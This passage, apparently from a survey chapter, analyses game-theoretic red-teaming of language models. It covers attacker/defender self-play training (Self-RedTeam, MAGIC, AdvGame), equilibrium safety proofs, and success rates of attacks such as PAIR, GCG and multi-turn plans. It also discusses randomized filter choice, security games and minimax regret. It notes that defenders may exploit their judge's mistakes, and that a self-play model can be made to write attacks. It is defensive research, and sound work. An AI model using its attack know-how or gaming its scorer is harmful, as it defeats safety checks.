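Wen and colleagues object that an average score of at least 0 still allows some harmful replies. Suppose there are only two possible prompts. The best reply to the first is a refusal, which scores 0, and the best reply to the second is a perfect answer, which scores 1. The defender refuses the first prompt and answers the second perfectly half the time and harmfully half the time, for an average of 0. The attacker always sends the first prompt and can't gain by switching, because both prompts average 0. The defender can't gain by changing its replies either, because it already gives the best reply to the first prompt and never receives the second. This is therefore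 a Nash equilibrium, even though half the replies to the second prompt would be harmful.

The flaw is the same as in Guess-the-Ace, where a maximin policy played badly at a decision that equilibrium play never reached. Wen and colleagues fix it by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply is optimal for every prompt, even those the attacker would never send. Every reply the defender might give must then have the highest score available for that prompt, since moving probability from a lower-scoring reply to a better one would raise the average. Because a safe reply always scores at least 0, the defender never gives a harmful one.

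A language model that samples its words gives almost any reply some tiny probability, so it can only approach this condition. The result still holds approximately. If harmful replies score −1 and the defender's average score on a prompt is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the defender gives a harmful reply to that prompt with probability at most $\varepsilon$. But this bound requires a small error on each prompt separately, while training measures the defender only on the prompts that the current attacker writes.

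### What the proofs leave open

The assumption about refusals is easy to satisfy. With MAGIC's weights, a refusal never scores below 0.5. But if the weight on refusing correctly were 2 instead of 0.5, refusing a benign request would score −1 and the proofs would no longer apply.

The scorer is a bigger problem, because both theorems define a safe reply as one that the scorer rates as safe. Liu and colleagues give some evidence that their gains are not just a result of fooling WildGuard. The trained models also did better according to other judges, and on tests with predefined labels. But Wen and colleagues report results for the same 320 harmful requests under two judges, and these diverge sharply after training. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for Qwen2.5-7B:

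| Model | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

MAGIC trained against Qwen3Guard, so some of its gap could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. Self-RedTeam trained against WildGuard and shows a similar gap, so Qwen3Guard's mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's finer scale, which they consider more rigorous. Whatever the cause, a defender could satisfy the theorem under one judge but not the other.

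Training also has to reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues point out that their defender's success rate against its training attacker settles near 100%, and Wen and colleagues describe their game as stabilizing at an equilibrium. Neither observation measures exploitability. The Go program trained in an arms race also rarely lost to the adversaries it trained against, but a new adversary was able to beat it.

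The theorem can still be used to rule out equilibrium, because a defender that reliably gives a harmful reply to even one prompt has not reached it. PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts after seeing the replies, still succeeded on 10.8% of requests against the 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model, down from 21.8%. Unless WildGuard would have rated all those replies as safe, that defender had not reached equilibrium. Llama's attacker had not reached it either, since it refused to write an attack about 25% of the time. Qwen's attackers almost never refused.

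Using one model as both attacker and defender also creates a safety problem. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender, because a user could send it the attacker's instructions. Liu and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend additional safeguards, such as a classifier that monitors the model's output.

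### Separate attackers

MAGIC trains two models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker first learns from examples covering 20 ways of rewriting requests, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to do this. Then each model trains in turn while the other is frozen. The defender sees each prompt before replying, and the alternating updates roughly imitate the best responses in the subgame perfect equilibrium.

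Wen and colleagues also trained defenders with a frozen attacker and with no attacker at all. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, show that an adapting attacker mainly helped to preserve helpfulness:

| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Benign look-alikes answered | Ordinary benign requests answered | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
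| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Adapting attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The full system gave more harmful replies than either simpler version but refused far fewer benign requests overall. This is a better balance, but if the adapting attacker were mainly finding weaknesses that the frozen one missed, we would expect the full system to give fewer harmful replies.

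Tests that paired the attackers with different defenders also suggest that a defender's results against its training partner don't reliably predict how it would do against a different attacker. On 600 harmful requests, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen model, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. The trained attacker also did better against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models. But against MAGIC's own defender, which had learned to handle this attacker particularly well, it succeeded only 9.0% of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%.

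### When the payoffs are not opposites

Paulus and colleagues first released the AdvGame system in December 2025. It also uses separate attacker and defender models, but drops the zero-sum payoff. They argue that setting the attacker's payoff to the negative of the defender's score makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. Training on such wins wouldn't make the defender robust to realistic attacks.

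The game reverses the players' goals depending on whether the seed is harmful or benign. On a harmful seed, the attacker wants the defender to comply, while the defender should deflect the request by offering safe, related information. On a benign seed, the attacker wants a deflection and the defender should comply. Gibberish helps neither player. An attack that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that preserves it.

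AdvGame also compares outputs in pairs. The attacker writes two prompts, and the defender gives two replies to each. A judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two winning replies to decide which prompt was the better attack. Paulus and colleagues expect comparisons to be more reliable than numerical scores, which are hard to keep consistent across topics.

Both players also pay a penalty for moving away from their original models, much like the pull towards a fixed policy in magnetic mirror descent. If $R(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the optimal defender chooses

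$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. No reply's probability falls to exactly zero unless it started there. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and the safe reply's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in AdvGame, the optimal defender still gives the harmful reply about once in 2,400 attempts.

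Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium for this game, but their derivation lets the defender's reply depend on the seed, which the real defender never sees. They also don't prove that the equilibrium defender is safe, so AdvGame has no counterpart to the other two theorems.

In their tests, AdvGame nevertheless had far fewer harmful replies than Self-RedTeam. Their comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B help to explain why. The table gives harmful replies in percent:

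| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| AdvGame with numerical scores and a standard training method | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to win | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| AdvGame, each reply scored separately | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| AdvGame, no running average of the models | 19.9 | 49.5 |

The version in the second row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, apart from its separate models and different payoffs. These changes seem to account for only part of the improvement. Paired comparisons and the running average mattered more than training the attacker. The running average generates the training examples and supplies the final models. Its benefit resembles that of averaging in CFR and the Generals.io agent, but CFR's guarantee doesn't carry over because averaging network weights is not the same as averaging policies.

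As safety improved, Llama answered fewer benign prompts that resemble attacks, with its rate falling from 98.8% to 69.9%. Qwen's rate fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough convincing prompts of this kind.

### How much the tests can tell

All three main studies tested their defenders against attack methods not used in training. They even share a base model and an attack, so it is possible to compare PAIR's success rates against Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

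| Tests run by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | The study's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5 | 18.5 | Self-RedTeam |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 (MAGIC) |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 (AdvGame) |

Self-RedTeam reduced PAIR's success by 39% in its developers' tests, but by 28% and 17% in the other two studies. The studies used different judges and attack settings, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. These figures are not enough to rank MAGIC against AdvGame.

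Attacks that differed in form from those used in training were often more successful. AdvGame trains on readable prompts, and its Qwen defender failed against 25.3% of attacks by GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for effective strings. MAGIC did even worse against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. At least one of ten attack plans worked for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% for the original model. A single plan worked against MAGIC 43.0% of the time.

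The main tests don't include training a new attacker against the finished, frozen defender, which is how the Go defences were broken. The nearest equivalent is probably AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies as it runs. In a comparison by Wen and colleagues, it succeeded against MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter defender 54.7% of the time, more often than PAIR, GCG and two other attacks.

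Newer systems still have similar limitations. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model for both roles, reports that the starting requests and the base model limit the variety of attacks it can discover. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that removing a model's safety training isn't enough to make it a good attacker, so a convincing test needs a model trained to attack. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains models that carry out tasks, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original defender and still succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender, which had trained alongside it.

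## What robust defence can be computed for red-teaming?

A developer who has measured how often a few filters fail against a fixed list of attacks can compute a robust defence that chooses among those filters at random. The calculation is the same as for Kuhn poker, and the guarantee is just as exact, but it covers only the attacks on the list. Nobody can do the same for a whole language model, because several conditions that the poker results depend on don't hold for language models.

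### Poker's conditions, one by one

| Condition | Poker | Red-teaming a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Written down, including who sees what | Partly known: attackers may have the model's weights, many accounts or other tools |
| Closed list of moves | Every legal bet is known | Any prompt is a legal move, and new kinds of attack keep appearing |
| Correct payoffs | Chips | A judge's rating of the reply, which may be wrong |
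| Opposed interests | Exactly opposed with two players | Roughly opposed, but attackers have varied aims and honest users bear some of the cost |
| Cheap simulator | Billions of hands | Each test needs a reply and a rating, and human attackers are hard to simulate |
| Computable best response | Exact for limit hold'em | Only lower bounds, from whichever attacks someone has tried |

An attacker's possible prompts could in principle all be listed, because language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁶¹ information sets in no-limit hold'em. For nearly all of these prompts, the developer has no way to know how the model responds. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, describe the same problem in computer security,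 where a defender often can't list every possible action. They call handling such "zero-day" attacks a critical modelling problem.

Payoffs are uncertain too, as the gap between the two judges' ratings of the same defenders showed in the previous section.

Before a poker agent by Li and Huang plays a new policy, it calculates how much a best-responding opponent could win from that policy, and discards the policy if the amount is over a preset budget. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't make it exceed the budget. An agent that used the same opponent model without this check, and mixed equilibrium play with a best response, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6 in Leduc hold'em. Language model developers can't run such a check before release because no known method finds the worst prompt.

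### Two filters and two kinds of attack

The conditions are easier to meet in a smaller game. Suppose a developer runs one of two filters on each request, because running both would refuse too many honest users. Tests against two families of attack give these rates of harm getting through:

| | Attack family 1 | Attack family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Filter B | 0.40 | 0.20 |

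An attacker who knows that the developer always uses A will choose family 2 and succeed half the time. Always using B is better, with a worst case of 0.40. If the developer instead uses A with probability $p$, drawn afresh for each request, the two families succeed at rates of

$$0.40-0.30\,p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.20+0.30\,p$$

The larger of these is smallest at $p=1/3$, where they are equal. Both families then succeed 30% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities. The developer can't do better, because an attacker who uses each family half the time succeeds 30% of the time against either filter.

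The rates are estimates. If each is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the real cap is at most $0.30+\varepsilon$. Testing each combination 1,000 times gives a margin of error of about 0.03 per rate.

A developer who doesn't know the rates can learn which filter to use. Hedge, the alternative to regret matching mentioned earlier, gives each filter a weight of $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the number of past attacks it would have let through, and picks filters in proportion to their weights. Let $\ell_t$ be the learner's probability of letting attack $t$ through. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the total weight after the attack is at most $e^{-\eta\ell_t+\eta^2/8}$ times what it was before. The total starts at 2 and never falls below the weight of the better filter, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. After $T$ attacks, therefore,

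$$\sum_t\ell_t-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

For $T=1{,}000$, the best choice of $\eta$ is about 0.074, which makes the right side $\sqrt{T\ln2/2}\approx18.6$. The learner's average harm is therefore at most about 0.019 above that of the best fixed filter in hindsight. Against these two families, the better filter in hindsight lets through at most 30% of attacks on average, so the learner lets through at most about 32% whatever the attacker does. The learner can also do much better than the fixed mixture. If 80% of attacks come from family 1, filter A lets through only 18%, and the learner at most about 20%.

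This bound requires full feedback, meaning that after each attack the developer finds out whether each filter would have let it through. The developer can find this out by rerunning logged prompts through the unused filter, but only for attacks they eventually notice. If the developer sees the result only for the filter used, the usual bound is about 0.053. Neither bound covers attacks that succeed unnoticed.

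### Where the guarantee stops

Now suppose attackers discover a third kind of attack, which gets past A 60% of the time and past B 90% of the time. The old mixture lets through

$$\tfrac13(0.60)+\tfrac23(0.90)=0.80$$

so the cap of 0.30 no longer holds. If the developer adds the new attack to the table and solves again, the answer is to use A every time, with a worst case of 0.60. A learner would also shift towards A. But low regret only protects against choosing the wrong filter, and here even the right one fails more often than not.

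The guarantee can also fail without a new family, because the rates are averages over test prompts and an attacker can pick the best prompt in a family. A prompt in family 1 that always gets past both filters would succeed every time, even though the family's averages are 0.10 and 0.40. Grouping attacks into families has the same weakness as grouping poker hands, where strong opponents could exploit the differences between hands in a group.

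Attackers can also try again. Ten independent attempts at 0.30 succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.70^{10}\approx0.97$$

To keep that probability below 5%, the developer would need to keep each attempt's chance of success to about 0.5%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are harder to get answered than others. In the earlier multi-turn test of MAGIC, ten attack plans would have had a 99.6% chance of at least one success if they were independent. The measured figure was 85.4%, so a patient attacker could still get most requests answered.

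For harm that can't be undone, such as the release of dangerous instructions, the first success may matter far more than all the later ones. A cap on average harm per attempt is then the wrong target, and the learner's bound would permit about 319 successes in 1,000 attempts. It makes more sense to treat the attacker's whole campaign as one game and count any success as a loss. This also brings in defences that work across attempts. If each blocked attempt leads to the account's suspension half the time, an attacker with one account and a success rate of 0.30 eventually succeeds with probability

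$$\frac{0.30}{1-0.70\times0.50}\approx0.46$$

however many times they try. Of course, this helps much less if they can open new accounts.

Honest users complicate the payoffs because the developer also loses when a filter wrongly refuses them. If that loss depends on the filter and not on the attack, attackers have the same best choices as before, and a linear program can still minimize the developer's worst-case total loss. In the original two-family game, the best mixture remains one third A unless the filters' refusal losses, measured per attack, differ by more than 0.30 of the loss from a successful attack. Beyond that point, the developer should always use the filter with the lower refusal loss.

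That limit is easy to reach when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, and B refuses one percentage point more of the honest requests than A does, B causes about ten extra refusals per attack. B is then worth using only if a successful attack is more than 33 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Game solving can't determine this ratio, because it is a value judgement.

### Randomized patrols

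Security agencies have used algorithms to compute random defences since 2007, mostly against terrorism. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a random schedule, and an attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities before choosing a target. The same order of moves applies to a released language model, which attackers can test as much as they like before doing anything harmful.

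Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. The first four payoff columns below come from the survey, as does the schedule, and the last column follows from them:

| Target | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded | Guarded | Defender's average if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 | −0.50 |
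| 2 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 4 | 1/2 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 | −10 | −5 | 10 | 2/3 | −4.67 |

With this schedule, the attacker expects exactly 0 from every target. The standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is best for the defender. Here that is target 1, so the defender expects −0.50. An equally rational attacker could choose target 4 instead, and the defender would expect −4.67.

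The usual justification for this assumption is that a small change can break the tie. For example, the defender can guard target 1 three percentage points less often and each of the others one point more often. The attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and the defender expects −0.53. But if the defender's estimate of one payoff is off by 7%, so that the attacker values a successful attack on target 4 at 10.7 instead of 10, the attacker prefers target 4 and the defender's expected payoff falls to −4.59.

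*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this fragility is typical. For almost every set of payoffs, the best commitment either involves no randomizing or leaves the attacker an equally good reply that is worse for the defender. Zero-sum games are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The filter game keeps this protection even when its payoffs include the burden on honest users, as long as that burden doesn't depend on the attack. It would lose that protection if attackers and the developer ranked harms differently.

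A defender who distrusts the estimates of the attacker's payoffs can ignore them and use a maximin policy. In the example, this means always guarding target 4 and guarding target 3 at least a third of the time. The defender's expected payoff is then at least −2 whatever the attacker wants, compared with −0.50 under the Stackelberg policy if its model is exactly right.

#### From airport checkpoints to port patrols

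The first deployed system was ARMOR, which has planned road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that the police might face several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. Turning this into an ordinary payoff table requires a column for every combination of the types' choices. With five types and eight targets, that would be 8⁵ = 32,768 columns.

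ARMOR's algorithm, DOBSS, handles each type separately, which takes only 40 attack variables in this case. Let $x_i$ be the probability of patrol plan $i$, and let $q_j^l$ be 1 if attacker type $l$ chooses target $j$ and 0 otherwise. The key constraint is

$$0\;\le\;a_l-\sum_i C_{ij}^l\,x_i\;\le\;(1-q_j^l)\,M$$

where $C_{ij}^l$ is the attacker's payoff and $M$ is a very large number. The left inequality makes $a_l$ at least as large as the payoff from any target. For the chosen target, the right side is zero, so that target must actually yield $a_l$ and is therefore a best response. The defender's expected payoff contains products of $x_i$ and $q_j^l$, and DOBSS replaces each with a single variable, much as the sequence form does. The 0-or-1 variables remain, however, so the running time can grow exponentially.

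Later systems also borrowed methods from game solving or used similar ones. In passenger screening, for example, the defender can have more than 10³³ possible plans. Sinha and colleagues list abstraction and double oracle among the ways to handle large security games.

PROTECT has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT* that a contractor's risk analysts set each target's value from factors such as economic damage and loss of life. The team used a zero-sum model for simplicity, but didn't assume a perfectly rational attacker. In their quantal response model, the attacker chooses target $t$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_a(t)}$, where $U_a(t)$ is the attacker's expected payoff. At $\lambda=0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response. The team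 considered values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 4 plausible and planned for 1.5.

In simulations, this policy did better than the maximin policy across the plausible range, and its lead grew when patrols didn't go exactly as planned. But the simulated attackers followed the same kind of model used to compute the policy, and no policy can do better than maximin against an attacker who best-responds perfectly.

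#### Did the patrols work?

The evidence for PROTECT is encouraging but mostly indirect. Before it was introduced, Boston's patrols were noticeably less frequent on one day of the week. Afterwards that pattern disappeared, and valuable targets got steady coverage. A Coast Guard team that played the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began reporting illicit activity with no increase in resources, though they received better patrol guidance at the same time.

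*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that police at Los Angeles airport used the ARMOR system for ten years and made significantly more seizures of guns and drugs after its introduction. Terrorist attacks were too rare to show whether ARMOR prevented any. Gun and drug seizures are a weak substitute measure, because the system's target values reflected the lives at risk in a terrorist attack.

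Fare evasion is common enough to test patrols against it directly. In a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles rail system in 2013, game-theoretic patrols caught significantly more evaders than an alternative. They also checked many more passengers, and the share caught evading was about the same, so most of the gain seems to have come from sending officers where the riders were. The trial was too short to show whether riders would learn to avoid the patrols. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes it as the largest field evaluation of security games up to then.

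Language-model developers are better placed to test their defences because they can collect thousands of attack attempts without waiting for a real attack.

#### What the critics dispute

Many objections concern what the defender has to know. *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024) finds that most of the 127 articles it covers assume perfect rationality, indifference to risk and complete information. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that most deployed systems don't account for uncertainty, because doing so makes large games too hard to solve. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) questions whether the Stackelberg model is always appropriate, since it assumes that the attacker observes the defender's policy before acting.

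Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that attackers conceal their beliefs and aims, that solutions are often sensitive to guesses about those beliefs and aims, and that planning for a ruthless, calculating opponent can be needlessly expensive. They propose that the defender use probabilities to describe its uncertainty about the attacker's aims and reasoning, work out what the attacker is likely to do, and choose the best response.

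In the original filter game, a developer who expects 60% of attacks to come from family 1 would always use A and expect harm of 0.26 per attack, less than the mixture's 0.30. If attackers noticed and all switched to family 2, harm would rise to 0.50. The forecast is worth using when attackers are slow to adapt, but that is a risky assumption for a public model that people can test at will and whose weaknesses they can share. Banks and colleagues don't consider any of their objections decisive, and they say their own method also takes significant effort.

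### When some attacks can't be stopped

Minimizing the worst case gives little guidance if one attack usually beats every filter. Suppose a third attack beats both filters 90% of the time. The worst case is then a 90% success rate for every mixture, so this criterion gives no reason to prefer the balanced mixture to always using A, even though family 2 succeeds against A 50% of the time.

Minimax regret, which the first section introduced, avoids this by judging a defence against the best one for each attack, not against one fixed filter for the whole series. If $\theta$ is the attack or environment, $\pi_\theta^*$ the best policy for it and $U$ the expected payoff, the aim is

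$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\big[U(\pi_\theta^*,\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

The developer has zero regret with either filter against the attack that beats both equally often, so that attack no longer affects the choice. Using B against family 1 gives a regret of 0.30, as does using A against family 2. Using each filter half the time limits the expected regret to 0.15. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds a similar pattern in choosing between a treatment and no treatment, where the minimax-regret policy randomizes only when the data don't show which is better.

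The earlier third attack, with rates of 0.60 and 0.90, shows how this aim differs from low exploitability:

| Policy | Harm, family 1 | Harm, family 2 | Harm, new attack | Exploitability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A half the time | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A one third of the time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Exploitability here is a mixture's worst-case harm minus 0.60, the lowest worst-case harm any mixture achieves. Always using A gives zero exploitability but the largest regret. Using A half the time gives the smallest possible regret, but if all attackers adopt the new attack, they succeed 75% of the time instead of 60%. So minimax regret looks like a poor rule for deployment when attackers can choose freely. Regret also measures a defence only against the available alternatives, so a developer with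 two bad filters can have low regret despite a lot of harm.

Regret is more promising as a training aim. An attacker rewarded for harm can keep sending an attack that no defence can stop, and the defender learns nothing from it. If the attacker is instead rewarded for regret, it earns nothing for such an attack and has to look for ones that a better defender would have stopped.

Researchers call the general method unsupervised environment design. A "teacher" chooses training environments, such as mazes or race tracks, in which the "student" has high regret, and the student trains on them until other environments give it higher regret. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), if the teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the student has the guarantee from the first section that it will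 succeed wherever success is possible. As in red-teaming self-play, training may not reach an equilibrium.

Computing the regret also requires the best policy for each environment, which is usually unknown. *TRACED* (2025) explains that existing methods therefore use substitutes. One averages how far results exceed the student's predictions, ignoring shortfalls. This measure can miss an environment where the student always fails and expects to fail, even if a better policy would succeed.

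For language models, a developer could compare the defender's reply with the best reply from several other models. This would give a lower bound on regret, because a better reply might exist. If a prompt defeats every model in the comparison, the measured regret would be zero, whether no model could withstand the prompt or these models just share a weakness.

Two methods in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) address related parts of the problem. MAESTRO jointly chooses the environment and the opponent in two-player zero-sum games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each, a store of environments where the student's estimated regret is high. Choosing them jointly matters because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average may not form the hardest pair.

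The other method, Rainbow Teaming, searches for varied prompts that cause a language model to misbehave. Developers can then use these prompts for testing and further training, as with Meta's Llama 3 models. Keeping many different kinds of attack broadens the list of known attacks but can't make it complete. The search uses a model to judge which prompts work better, rather than measuring regret, so it can still favour attacks that no available defence would stop.
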